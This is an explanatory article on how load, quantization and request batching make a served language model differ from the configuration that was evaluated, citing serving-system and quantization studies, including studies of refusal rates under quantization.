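# How load changes the AI model users get, and what that does to evaluations

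## How a language model is served, and why demand strains it

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Given a prompt, it calculates which token (a word or piece of a word) should come next, adds that token to the text, and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. Its weights, billions of numbers set during training, hold what it has learned. Serving a model means running it for users, which companies do on graphics processors (GPUs) in data centres. Users reach the model through an app or from their own software, and many users share each machine.

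Developers, and sometimes outside testers, evaluate a model before release by giving it questions and tasks and scoring the results, to find out what it can do and whether it behaves dangerously. People then quote the scores under the model's public name. But the model's answers depend on the numerical precision, software, settings and prompts as well as the weights. The *evaluated configuration* is the combination of all these in use when someone tested the model. The *served configuration* is the combination in use when the system answers a given user's request. A company can change any part of it without changing the model's name, and one reason to do so is load, the demand on a serving system at a given moment relative to its capacity.

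### From arrival to answer

A request first reaches a gateway, software between the internet and the machines running the model. In llm-d, an open-source serving system, the gateway layer decides whether to admit the request, queues it by priority if the machines are busy, and picks a server based on live measurements and what each server already has in memory.

An inference engine on the chosen server then processes the request. Gordic's *Inside vLLM* describes how vLLM, a widely used open-source engine, does this. The engine splits the prompt into tokens and puts the request in a waiting queue, ordered by arrival or by priority. When the request's turn comes, the first stage is prefill, in which the model reads the prompt, all at once or in large chunks, and produces the first token of the answer. The second stage is decoding, in which the model normally produces one token per pass until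 it emits an end marker or hits a length limit.

During prefill the GPU is busy calculating, while during decoding it is busy fetching data, because it has to load all the model's weights from memory to compute even one more token. Doing that for a single user would be wasteful, so the engine computes the next token for a group of requests, called a batch, at the same time. In vLLM the batch can change after every pass as finished requests leave and waiting ones join, which engineers call continuous batching. The engine therefore generates a user's answer alongside a changing set of other users' requests.

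The engine also stores two sets of intermediate results, the keys and values, for every token processed, so that the model can continue the text without reprocessing it. This store, the KV cache, grows with every token and is normally kept until the request ends. vLLM allocates the memory in blocks of 16 tokens. If the blocks run out, the engine can evict a low-priority request, discard its stored results and recompute them later.

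### What runs out, and how waiting grows

Processing speed and cache memory together set how many requests a machine can handle. Nie, Si and Zhou (2026), in *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Stability Analysis of LLM Inference*, derived a formula for the limit:

$$\mu = \frac{M}{\bar{b}\,G}$$

Here μ is the number of requests a GPU can complete per second, M the number of tokens its cache can hold, and b̄ the time one pass takes. G is the average request's total use of memory, counted as tokens held times passes for which the cache holds them. For a prompt of s tokens and an answer of o tokens, G is roughly s·o + o²/2: the prompt sits in memory for the whole answer, while the answer itself piles up token by token. (The exact version adds a small term for reading the prompt.)

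Nie and colleagues checked this on an A100, a common data-centre GPU, running a small open model, Llama 3 8B. The cache held 131,000 tokens, a pass took 0.0372 seconds, and prompts and answers each ranged from 10 to 1,600 tokens. That makes G about 1.08 million, and the formula gives 3.26 requests per second, close to the 3.39 the GPU actually processed. When requests arrived at 1 or 3 per second, the queue rarely held more than five. At 5 per second, it grew steadily throughout the test, as expected, because about 1.6 more requests arrived each second than the GPU could process. Nie and colleagues also proved that above the limit no scheduling policy can stop the queue from growing, since reordering it only changes who waits.

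The same formula gives a rough estimate of how much capacity a provider gains by reducing the resources each request uses. Storing the cache with half the bits doubles M, and so doubles capacity. Halving the length of every answer, with prompts unchanged, raises capacity about two and a half times in the A100 example, because shorter answers need less memory and release it sooner. Both estimates assume that a pass takes as long as before. These gains are large and need no new hardware, and engineers do make such changes. In one experiment in *Shift Parallelism* (2025), a 32-billion-parameter model could not keep up with a replay of recorded chat traffic. Waiting times fell after its KV cache was switched from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers.

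Requests slow down before a server reaches full capacity. *LLM Inference Under Bursty Workload Distribution* (2026) describes the textbook model, a queue with one server and random arrivals. In that model, when the server is busy half the time, the average request takes twice as long as it would on an idle server. It takes ten times as long at 90% busy and a hundred times as long at 99%. A real engine works on dozens of requests at once, so its delays stay small up to a higher load and then climb more abruptly. A classical queue with many identical servers is a closer match, and *Asymptotic Optimality of cμ-Rule for LLM Inference Scheduling under Memory Constraint* (2026) derives this match mathematically, provided the service rates account for cache memory. Real traffic also comes in bursts, which the textbook model leaves out and which lengthen the waits.

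Measurements show that heavy load delays responses. In a simulation in *Auto-Scaling Heterogeneous Neural Processing Units for Energy and Cost-Efficient LLM Serving* (2026), prefill throughput levelled off at 8 requests per second, and beyond that rate the delay before the first token rose drastically. In *A Year in LLM Serving*, Nixon, Durbin and colleagues (2026) found that on the most heavily loaded production servers the slowest first tokens came much later, especially for long prompts, while decoding time depended mainly on the length of the answer. In *Cheaply Evaluating Inference Efficiency Metrics for Autoregressive Transformer APIs*, Narayanan, Santhanam and colleagues (2023) found that heavy load doubled the running time of requests at some commercial providers. These studies measured delay, which need not make an answer worse.

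### How uneven demand is

Requests arrive unevenly, so no fixed number of GPUs suits demand at all times. *IC-Cache* (Yu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) analyses a published trace (a log of when requests arrived and how long they were) from Microsoft's Azure cloud and finds peaks up to 25 times the off-peak load, with some surges building within minutes. *DualScale* (2026) examines a seven-day Azure trace at finer resolution and finds bursts at every timescale from hours down to tenths of a second.

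The Azure ratio is the extreme end of what one service saw. Other traces give a more varied picture.

| Trace | Size | Daily pattern | Other findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba's cloud (Xiang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ServeGen*) | 3.54 billion requests, four months | Afternoon peaks, early-morning lows | A few large clients cause most of the bursts |
| A platform for open models (Nixon and colleagues) | 6.12 billion requests, April 2025 to April 2026 | Busiest in the afternoon and evening, UTC, on weekdays | Volume peaked in late summer and autumn, then fell |
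| A global marketplace for computing power (Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *FineServe*) | 1.48 billion requests, four months | No pronounced daily cycle in volume | The busiest 5% of seconds carry from 9.5% to as much as 18% of an hour's requests |

The marketplace is the exception. Its customers are spread across time zones, so its total load hardly changes over the day, and comparing noon with midnight on such a platform would mean comparing similar loads. Load there still spikes, but from second to second.

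Request counts can also mislead, because requests vary in length. Nie and colleagues found that the same A100 handled 3.39 ordinary requests per second but only 0.61 when the questions came with long documents. The mix of requests changes over the day and over the year. For one mid-sized Alibaba model, Xiang and colleagues found that prompts grew 13% longer on average between midnight and afternoon, while answers became 18% shorter. In Nixon and colleagues' trace, the median answer fell over several months from a few hundred tokens to under a hundred. The users and the popular models changed over the same months, so the drop alone is not evidence that anyone shortened the answers.

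### What a provider can do when demand exceeds capacity

Buying enough hardware for the peak is the obvious remedy, but it is expensive. Suppose a service on those A100s peaks at 100 requests per second and drops to 4 when quiet, the Azure ratio. To keep the GPUs 90% busy, it needs 33 of them at the peak and two in the trough, so the other 31 sit idle unless the operator has other work for them. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, addressed this in early 2025 by serving users from all its machines by day and moving some of them to research and training at night. Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism* reproduces DeepSeek's figures for one 24-hour period, with 278 eight-GPU machines in use at the peak and about 227 on average.

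Operators can also make users wait. The *Flow Control Layer User Guide* for Gateway API Inference Extension, an open-source gateway component, says that under heavy load "operators must choose how the system degrades." If the servers accept every request, answers start quickly but then arrive slowly, whereas holding requests at the gateway delays the first word but lets the rest arrive at a normal pace. By default, the component treats the servers as saturated once the KV cache is 80% full.

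A provider can also turn requests away. Google Cloud's *About GKE Inference Gateway powered by llm-d* describes a setting that drops less urgent work when resources are short. Charging more at busy times is a gentler way to reduce load. From mid-August 2026, DeepSeek charged twice as much at peak hours as at other times. According to Rai (2026), in *DeepSeek increases prices for AI services by multiple times*, the scheme was meant to move customers' work to less congested periods. The Standard later reported that the company had made weekends off-peak as well. TechNode listed the weekday peak windows as 9 a.m. to noon and 2 to 6 p.m. in Beijing, so a tester in New York who chose 3 a.m. on a weekday to avoid heavy traffic would be testing during the afternoon peak.

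A provider can add machines, queue requests, refuse some of them or raise prices without changing the model, so users who get an answer can still get the one the evaluated configuration would have given. The remaining option is to use fewer computing resources per request by serving a smaller model, reducing the amount of reasoning or running the model at lower numerical precision. Yu and colleagues built a system that uses current load to help decide whether to send a request to a large model or to a small one given examples of the large model's past answers. They measured 1.4 to 5.9 times the throughput with no loss of quality on their tests. Their research system shows that this option is workable, but not whether any company has adopted it.

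### One gap, several causes

In a hypothetical example, a company tests its model at 3 a.m. on its own idle machine. The model answers 82% of 1,000 questions correctly, and the company publishes that score. At noon, a customer sends the same questions to the public service with the same settings, and 74% of the answers are correct. A gap that wide is very unlikely to be due to chance.

The company may have tested the model at full precision but sell a quantized version, which stores or computes the model's numbers with fewer bits. That is a static difference, present at all hours. Or the gateway may follow a rule that cuts the model's reasoning short when the servers are nearly full. This is graceful degradation, in which the company gives everyone a version that needs less compute so that the service does not fail under overload. Or there may be a bug in the code that restores evicted requests,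 which never runs at night because nothing needs evicting. In that case nobody chose the lower quality, and the company may not know about it. The rule and the bug both produce load-dependent degradation, a fall in answer quality caused by high load. It is also possible that the company installed a new version at 9 a.m. and load had nothing to do with the change.

Further runs on the public service would separate some of these stories:

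| Cause | 3 a.m., before the noon run | Noon | 3 a.m., the next night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantized version on sale | 74% | 74% | 74% |
| Rule that cuts reasoning under load | 82% | 74% | 82% |
| Bug that only load exposes | 82% | 74% | 82% |
| New version installed at 9 a.m. | 82% | 74% | 74% |

The customer's single noon run supports only the claim that the served model differs from the evaluated one. Showing that the service changes over time requires at least two runs on the same public endpoint (the address at which a provider serves a named model). Attributing the change to load requires scores that fall when the machines are busy and recover when they are not, over enough days to rule out a coincidence with an update. Even then, an outsider can't tell the rule from the bug without the company's records or an honest explanation from the company.

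The customer in the example was right to send the same questions each time. Satisfaction ratings or error rates from live traffic would be much weaker evidence, because afternoon requests differ from midnight requests, at least at Alibaba. An unchanged model could look worse in the afternoon simply because people were asking it harder questions.

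## Storing and computing the model with fewer bits

Developers usually store a model's weights as 16-bit numbers. Quantization reduces these, or other numbers the model uses while running, to 8 bits or fewer, which saves memory and often time. Whether the model still performs as well depends on the number of bits, the method of rounding and the task.

### How the rounding works

In the simplest method, software takes a group of weights, finds the largest in absolute value, and picks a scale s that maps it onto the largest available integer. It then divides every weight by the scale and rounds to the nearest integer. With b bits:

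$$s=\frac{\max_i |w_i|}{2^{b-1}-1},\qquad q_i=\mathrm{round}\!\left(\frac{w_i}{s}\right),\qquad \hat{w}_i=s\,q_i$$

The machine stores the integers q and the scale. To use a weight, it multiplies the two and gets ŵ, which is close to the original w but seldom equal to it. Eight bits allow integers from −127 to 127, four bits only −7 to 7. Five invented weights come out like this:

| Original weight | 8-bit integer | Reconstructed | 4-bit integer | Reconstructed |
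|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.42 | 59 | 0.418 | 3 | 0.386 |
| −0.17 | −24 | −0.170 | −1 | −0.129 |
| 0.05 | 7 | 0.050 | 0 | 0.000 |
| −0.90 | −127 | −0.900 | −7 | −0.900 |
| 0.31 | 44 | 0.312 | 2 | 0.257 |

The scale is about 0.007 at 8 bits and 0.129 at 4 bits, so the steps are about 18 times as wide at 4 bits. Rounding changes each weight by at most 0.002 at 8 bits, but at 4 bits it reduces the smallest weight to zero and shrinks 0.31 by a sixth.

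Much of that damage comes from the −0.90, which sets the scale for the whole group. Without it, the 4-bit scale would be 0.06 and the other four weights would all be restored to within 0.01 of their original values. Engineers therefore keep the groups small, which means storing more scales. In *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, Kaya (2026) tested a common format in which every 64 weights share a scale and an offset, so a "4-bit" weight takes up 4.5 bits.

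Plain rounding rounds each weight independently. GPTQ and AWQ, two widely used alternatives, run sample text through the model (a step called calibration) and use the results to choose a rounding that changes the model's outputs less. Another option is FP8, a family of 8-bit floating-point formats. Their values lie close together near zero and further apart for large numbers, so an outlier causes less rounding error in the small values stored alongside it.

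### Weights, activations and the KV cache

A provider can quantize the weights, the KV cache or the activations (the intermediate numbers the model computes for each token). The savings differ, as the figures in Cloudflare's *Smaller, faster, safer* (August 2026) show. Cloudflare hosts other developers' open models in its data centres.

Smaller weights mainly save memory and speed up decoding, since the GPU has less data to fetch on each pass. Cloudflare cut the weights of GLM 5.2, a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, from 8 bits to 4, which shrank the model from 705 to 421 gigabytes. Tokens arrived 55% faster for a single user and 16% faster with 64 requests at once. But prefill slowed from about 10,160 tokens per second to 8,660, because the GPU had to expand the 4-bit weights before multiplying with them.

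To speed up the arithmetic itself, a provider has to quantize the activations as well, so that the GPU can multiply 8-bit numbers directly. Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2025) report in *NestedFP* that this can double peak speed on recent Nvidia chips compared with 16-bit arithmetic.

Storing the KV cache in fewer bits makes room for more users. Cloudflare stores the cache of Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, in 8 bits instead of 16, which raised the cache's capacity from about 686,000 tokens to 1.37 million. With 32 requests at once, the 8-bit version was slightly slower, at 1,489 tokens per second against 1,558. But the 16-bit cache could hold only 32 requests, while the 8-bit cache held 64 and reached 2,192 tokens per second, a gain of 41%. By the capacity formula in the previous section, throughput would have doubled if each pass took the same time, but a pass over a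 bigger batch takes longer.

### What quantization costs, by bit width and task

Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization Degradation in Large Language Models*, ran more than 800 evaluations on 76 quantized versions of open models. They measured retention, the share of its above-chance score that a model keeps. These are their results for the Qwen3 family, with weights quantized by GPTQ:

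| Bits per weight | 0.6 billion weights | 1.7 billion | 4 billion | 8 billion | 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 100.7% | 100.8% | 100.1% | 100.2% | 100.1% |
| 4 | 70.8% | 80.7% | 95.4% | 95.9% | 98.1% |
| 3 | 30.6% | 44.2% | 72.4% | 81.2% | 87.9% |
| 2 | 6.3% | 3.6% | 2.5% | 2.2% | 8.4% |

These models had no measurable loss in performance at 8 bits and lost nearly all of it at 2 bits. In between, the loss depends heavily on the quantization method. Going from 4 bits to 3 lowered retention by a median of 43.7 points with plain rounding, 12.7 with GPTQ and 5.9 with SpQR, which stores the most sensitive weights at higher precision. A provider that discloses only the bit width therefore leaves out much of what a customer needs to know. The loss also depends on the type of task, and at 3 bits the 4-billion-parameter model kept 85% of its score on commonsense questions but only about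 66% on knowledge and reasoning.

Long reasoning is even more fragile, probably because small errors can build up over thousands of tokens. In *Quantization Inflates Reasoning*, Lian, Krichene and colleagues (2026) tested a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 reasoning model on the 30 competition problems of AIME 2025. It solved 76.7% at 16 bits, 80.0% with 4-bit AWQ and 20.0% with 3-bit AWQ. The gain at 4 bits is a difference of one problem, too small to be meaningful, but the drop at 3 bits is much too large to be chance. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, the 3-bit model scored 48%, compared with 50% for the original. On short Python tasks, the score fell from 92% to 41%. A 30-billion-parameter model lost less on the competition problems, falling from 86.7% to 73.3%.

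Quantized models also tend to write longer reasoning. Across the reasoning benchmarks, the 4-billion-parameter model's reasoning grew by an average of 8% with 4-bit AWQ and 276% with 3-bit AWQ. In one test at 4 bits, Lian and colleagues found that longer answers cancelled out the time saved by generating each token faster, and the run took 292 seconds, compared with 285 at 16 bits. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026) reports that, across 28 pairings of model and quantization method, the versions that lost the most accuracy tended to write the longest reasoning. Longer answers can therefore use up some of the capacity a provider saves by quantizing too far.

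Most of these models are small, and large ones generally lose less, so the figures may overstate the loss at the biggest services. Large models can still lose a lot, however. Mekala, Atmakuru and colleagues (2025), in *Does quantization affect models' performance on long-context tasks?*, tested models from 2024 on inputs of up to 128,000 tokens. On average, the 8-bit versions lost less than one point and the 4-bit versions lost between 1.8 and 6.9, depending on the method. But with one 4-bit format, Llama 3.1 70B lost 59 points on a test of finding facts in long passages, while Qwen2.5 72B gained 0.6 points with the same format.

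That format also took 14 points off the scores in widely written languages other than English, whereas no 4-bit method cost more than 4.6 points in English. Later work found similar gaps:

- Thomas (2026), in *Language-Conditional Dequantization*, quantized models of under 4 billion weights to 3 bits. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, worsened two to four times as much in other languages as in English.
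- In *The Multilingual Quantization Tax* (2026), quantization lowered the accuracy of a 4-billion Qwen 3.5 model by 1.00% on questions written in Swahili and by 11.65% on questions translated into it.
- *The Uneven Impact of Post-Training Quantization in Machine Translation* (2025) covers 55 language pairs. Large models mostly translated well even at low precision, but some quantized models could no longer translate certain Indic languages into English at all.

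A provider that checks a quantized model only on short English questions would miss nearly all of these losses.

The evidence on 8-bit KV caches is mostly reassuring. In *The State of FP8 KV-Cache and Attention Quantization in vLLM*, Kübler, Kurtić and colleagues compared 8-bit and 16-bit caches on Qwen models of about 30 billion weights. The 8-bit cache lowered scores by at most two points on mathematics, science and coding. On long documents, the models they tested kept at least 94% of their 16-bit score. But accuracy depends as much on the software as on the number format. On one generation of Nvidia GPUs, the code lost precision when adding very long sums, which reduced accuracy at finding a fact in a 128,000-token text from 91% to 13%. A fix brought it back to 89%. vLLM had offered the 8-bit option for some time before these tests exposed the fault, which short questions would not have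 revealed.

Some quantized models fail almost completely. In *Broken on Arrival*, Patodiya (2026) tested 305 files from the official library of Ollama, a popular program for running models locally. Seven of them, all heavily quantized versions of small models, solved at most 6 of 164 programming tasks. Patodiya rebuilt five of the seven from the original weights and got exactly the same numbers, so those files had not been corrupted. Rounding without calibration had ruined the models. At three levels of quantization, calibration raised one model's score from zero to between 76 and 113 tasks. The broken files still produced text at normal speed, so a check only for crashes or delays would have missed the problem.

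### The same score from different answers

Quantization can change a model's answers without changing its benchmark score. If it turns 25 right answers wrong and 25 wrong answers right, the score stays the same even though 50 answers have changed.

Kaya measured this kind of churn in three chat models of 3 to 4 billion weights, using 562 harmful requests in a test that makes refusing harder. The 8-bit version of Qwen2.5-3B predicted ordinary text as well as the original did, but an automated judge's verdict on whether the reply was harmful changed for 9.6% of the requests. The overall rate of harmful replies rose by only 0.7 points because roughly 29 replies became harmful while 25 stopped being so. In the other two models, 10.1% and 3.0% of the verdicts changed, again with no significant change in the rate. These changes were not random variation between runs, since the unquantized Qwen2.5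 and Llama models produced identical text every time when Kaya reran 100 of the requests.

Kaya attributes the flips to the models always choosing the most probable token. When two candidates are nearly tied, a tiny rounding error can change which one ranks first, and the rest of the reply continues from a different token. Many replies in the test were also close to the line between complying and refusing, so flips are probably rarer on most other tasks.

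This churn doesn't matter to an evaluator who only wants the average, but it does matter to people who rely on particular answers, such as a developer whose product passed a fixed list of prompts or an auditor who reported that a model refused a specific request. Because of it, a single changed answer also doesn't prove that a model has become worse.

A model stored with fewer bits can also get about the same score while behaving differently. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Mehboob, Shafique and colleagues (2026) gave competition problems to coding agents, which can run their programs and revise them. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model succeeded in 27 of 345 attempts at 16 bits, and in 17 of those successes it never ran its code. With 4-bit AWQ it succeeded 25 times and ran its code in all 25. Neither 4-bit method caused a statistically significant drop in accuracy in any of the four models tested, but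 with so few successes the experiment could have missed a real loss. The largest drop, from 13.9% to 10.7% in a 32-billion-parameter model, came close to significance.

### Refusals and other safety behaviour

Safety evaluations often measure how often a model refuses harmful requests. Quantization can lower that rate, raise it or leave it unchanged, and the model's general quality does not reliably predict which will happen.

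*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared 51 combinations of model and format, using six models of up to about 7 billion weights. In ten of the combinations, refusals fell by 11 to 68 points while text quality improved or fell by no more than about two points. These ten included seven of the study's eleven 4-bit AWQ and GPTQ versions. In GGUF, a file format popular for local use, versions with 5 bits or more changed refusals by less than 3 points. AI judges did the scoring, and a second judge confirmed all ten cases. The quality measures are less convincing because they rely heavily on similarity to reference texts. One of them rose by 8 points in a model whose refusals had fallen sharply, which is hard to see as a real improvement.

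Kadadekar found 21 to 23 points fewer refusals in 4-bit versions of Llama 3.2 3B, but Kaya, who registered the main tests in advance, got the opposite result for the same model. On 400 jailbreak prompts, which are worded to get around a model's refusals, it complied 45.0% of the time at 16 bits and 34.8% at 4 bits. The 4-bit version also refused more harmless requests written in the same style, so it had become more cautious but no better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. The two studies used different prompts and different 4-bit methods, and either could explain the disagreement.

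The quantization method is probably part of the cause. When Kaya replaced the real rounding errors with shuffled or random errors of the same size, the effect averaged close to zero, so the particular pattern of errors had caused the shift. A widely used 4-bit GGUF format left the model's compliance unchanged, and Kadadekar also measured only small changes with that format. In the test that makes refusing harder, the rate of harmful replies from another of Kaya's models, Qwen2.5-3B, rose from 18.0% to 24.2% at 4 bits. Nobody could have predicted these results from the bit width, so each quantized version needs its own comparison with the original.

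Quantizing only the KV cache can also weaken refusals. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou, 2026) tested this on eleven models of 3.8 to 72 billion weights, counting how many of the original refusals turned into compliance. With a 4-bit cache, Mistral 7B lost 15.2% of its refusals, although its perplexity rose by only 3%. Gemma 2 9B held steady down to 3 bits but lost 91.8% of its refusals at 2 bits, while Qwen2.5 7B had already broken down at 6 bits. In some models the cause was the outlier problem from the worked example. A few large values set the scale, and rounding erased smaller values that refusals depended on. vLLM already supports caches in this range, and the vLLM study *A First Comprehensive Study of TurboQuant* benchmarks formats with as few as 3 bits.

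Xu and colleagues also tested real 8-bit caches in vLLM with Qwen2.5 7B, the most fragile model in their study. The share of its refusals that turned into compliance was 7.1% with e4m3, the more precise of two common FP8 formats, and 30.3% with the other. These figures leave out any requests that went from compliance to refusal, so the net fall in refusals could be smaller. However, a simulated 8-bit format with evenly spaced values flipped only 0.2% of refusals, which suggests that ordinary variation explains little of the 7.1%.

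### Precision that changes with load

All these experiments kept the model at the same precision throughout. In a live service, the effect of a fixed precision would not change with load. But a server could run at 16 bits when it has few requests and switch to fewer bits when requests pile up, and researchers have built at least two systems that do this.

Keeping both a 16-bit and an 8-bit copy of the model takes 50% more memory than keeping the 16-bit copy alone, which leaves less room for the KV cache. Lee and colleagues' system, NestedFP, avoids this by splitting each 16-bit weight into two 8-bit halves. The upper half can be used alone as an 8-bit weight, and the two halves together restore the original exactly.

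A 16-bit floating-point number has one sign bit, five exponent bits, which set its rough size, and ten fraction bits. In almost all the layers that Lee and colleagues examined, no weight was larger than 1.75, so the first exponent bit was always zero and they could drop it when splitting the number. The upper half holds the sign, the other four exponent bits and the fraction rounded to three bits. The lower half holds the last eight fraction bits. The third fraction bit is therefore in both halves, and if the two copies differ, the GPU reverses a rounding step when it rebuilds the number. Layers with larger weights always run at 16 bits.

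Lee and colleagues tested switching between 16 and 8 bits with Llama 3.1 8B on a single H100 GPU, replaying a minute of scaled-down Azure traffic that varied between 1 and 11 requests per second. The target was at most 33 milliseconds per token. The server missed this target for 19 seconds when it always used 16 bits. With switching, it missed the target for 8 seconds, no more than when it always used 8 bits, and it still ran at 16 bits over 68% of the time. On three benchmarks of mathematics, knowledge and reasoning, the model scored 0.3 to 0.9 points lower in 8-bit mode. That would count as load-dependent degradation, but few users would notice it. The benchmarks did not cover refusals or long contexts.

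*Efficient and Workload-Aware LLM Serving via Runtime Layer Swapping* (Su, Lan and colleagues, 2025) describes MorphServe, a system that switches some of a model's layers to 4 bits when load is high. Before the model goes into service, MorphServe ranks the layers by how much quantizing each one changes the output. During service, it monitors for signs of heavy load, such as a KV cache more than 85% full or a queueing delay above 100 milliseconds. When it detects them, it replaces the least sensitive layers with 4-bit versions, which takes about 6 milliseconds per layer for Llama 2 7B, and gives the freed memory to the cache. When the load falls, it restores the full-precision layers.

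Answers in progress continue through the swap, so a reply can start at full precision, run with a few 4-bit layers during a burst of traffic, and finish at full precision. Swapping back does not undo the effect, because the tokens generated during the burst stay in the text and later tokens depend on them.

In tests on summarization and reading comprehension, MorphServe's more cautious mode lowered quality scores by 0.1% to 2.2%, whereas keeping the whole model at 4 bits lowered them by 2.3% to 9.5%. The 95th-percentile delay before the first token shrank by a factor of 2.2 to 3.9. The quality figures are averages over quiet and busy periods, so replies written during bursts must have lost more quality than these figures show. Su and colleagues used older models and did not test long reasoning or refusals.

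NestedFP and MorphServe are research systems, tested by replaying logged traffic on a few GPUs. Neither paper reports that a company uses the system for customers. The experiments show that a server can adjust precision to load from one moment to the next while the model's name and every setting visible to the user stay the same. If a provider did this, an evaluation on a quiet server would test only the full-precision mode.

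### Cloudflare's 8-bit cache

When Cloudflare serves Kimi K2.6 to customers, it uses an 8-bit cache for decoding and a 16-bit cache for prefill, where memory is not the bottleneck. Precision therefore depends on the stage of processing and does not change with load, even though the 8-bit cache is meant to fit in more simultaneous requests.

Cloudflare reported "no change in model accuracy" and published its test results:

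| Test | 16-bit cache | 8-bit cache |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 94.24 | 94.09 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 66.72 | 67.49 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 89.11 | 89.04 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder questions) | 80.29 | 79.29 |
| Valid tool calls | 92.2% | 92.6% |
| Internal benchmark | 61 of 63 | 61 of 63 |

Most of these differences are negligible, but the one-point fall on MMLU-Pro is harder to dismiss. If Cloudflare ran all of the test's roughly 12,000 questions, a fall of this size is about the largest that chance would plausibly produce.

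The tests also left out coding, although Cloudflare had promoted the model for it. Cloudflare's *Moonshot AI Kimi K2.6 now available on Workers AI* (2026) advertised the model's ability to handle long coding tasks and quoted a score of 80.2 on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software. In a Hacker News discussion of *Smaller, faster, safer*, a commenter called scrlk objected that the evaluation covered only one model and had no coding benchmark, even though small errors in tool calls add up over a long task. Another commenter, lostmsu, complained that many of the tests were short and nearly saturated, and that Cloudflare had disclosed the quantization in a blog post instead of on the model's page.

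A third commenter pointed to the vLLM tests, in which an 8-bit cache reduced coding performance only slightly. But Kübler and colleagues ran those tests on models other than Kimi K2.6, and Xu and colleagues found that cache quantization harms some models much more than others. The 8-bit cache probably does little harm to Kimi K2.6's answers to short questions, but its effect on long coding tasks and on refusals is unknown. Cloudflare could settle the coding question by running SWE-Bench Verified with both caches.

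## How other users' requests can change an answer

A busy server can give a different answer from an idle one even when the weights, precision and settings are fixed, because it computes each user's tokens in a batch with other users' tokens. The difference usually comes from rounding, which changes the wording more or less at random but does not affect average scores. Software faults and a few design choices, however, can make answers worse.

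### Why the batch affects rounding

Computers keep a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds 1,000 and 4 first, it gets 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8 and then 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

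The order of addition also changes totals in bfloat16, a 16-bit format in which many models run. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. In that order the total is about 1.008, but if the 1 comes before the 0.0027, the total is exactly 1. With 32-bit numbers, both orders give the same total.

The programs that do a model's arithmetic on a GPU, called kernels, add numbers in an order that depends on the batch size. With a large batch, each of the GPU's cores can compute whole sums on its own. With a small batch, there may be too few sums to keep every core busy, so the kernel splits each sum across several cores and then adds up the partial totals. This changes the order of the additions, which changes the last digits of the result.

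Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from September 2025, identifies this as the main reason hosted models vary even at temperature zero, the setting at which a model always takes the most probable token. The same matrix multiplication, run 1,000 times on the same data, gave exactly the same result every time. This counts against the explanation many engineers had given, that the variation comes from GPU cores finishing in an unpredictable order. The server's calculation is repeatable if the whole batch is the same, but a user can't arrange that because the batch depends on who else is using the service.

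Besides varying the batch size, an engine may split a long prompt into chunks, reuse stored results from an earlier request, or discard a request's cache and recompute it. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested such changes in vLLM's standard mode with Llama 3.1 8B, comparing the model's scores for every possible next token. The scores were identical in 177 of 296 comparisons when only the batch changed, and in 49 of 90 when only the chunks changed.

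More load doesn't necessarily mean more change. In one test in *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), a prompt got a different answer when it shared a batch with seven copies of itself than when it ran alone, but batches of 32 and 128 changed nothing. Later repeats didn't reproduce that pattern. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) reports that, in a very small Qwen model, batching at least slightly disturbed more than half of the token choices at a length of 256 tokens and none at 512. Testing only at 512 tokens would have missed the effect.

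### From a rounding error to a different text

As with quantization, these rounding errors matter mainly when two tokens are almost equally likely. Yuan and colleagues show two runs of one question that produce the same text up to a certain word. In the first run, the next word is "know" with a probability of 49.75% and "have" with 43.91%. In the second, "have" is ahead by 46.65% to 46.64%, so the texts diverge.

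That is about the smallest shift a rounding error can cause, even though it looks big. The model gives each candidate a score, called a logit. The ratio of two candidates' probabilities is *e* raised to the difference between their logits. *Factorized Context Attention* (2026) notes that the logits it measured move in steps of 0.125 in bfloat16. Since *e* to the power 0.125 is 1.13, a single step turns a tie into 49.75% against 43.91%.

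Thinking Machines Lab sent a large Qwen model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City", both of which are right. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) compares the answers to 350 requests run one at a time with the answers to the same requests run at six per second. The two answers to each request usually matched for hundreds of tokens, but they hardly matched after the first difference.

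### Different texts, same average

Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, gave two models the 1,319 school mathematics problems of GSM8K at three levels of load, using SGLang, another open-source engine. Between the three runs, the text changed on 790 problems for Qwen3-30B-A3B and on 484 for Llama 3.1 70B. The final answer changed on only 33 and 16, and accuracy stayed flat:

| Model | 8 problems at a time | 64 at a time | All at once |
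|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 93.71% | 93.93% | 94.01% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 94.69% | 94.92% | 94.62% |

The last column shows a deliberate overload, and neither model did noticeably worse there. Some answers went from right to wrong, and about as many went from wrong to right. *Factorized Context Attention* shows the same pattern on a multiple-choice test, where batches of eight changed at most six of 225 answers and shifted the number correct by no more than three.

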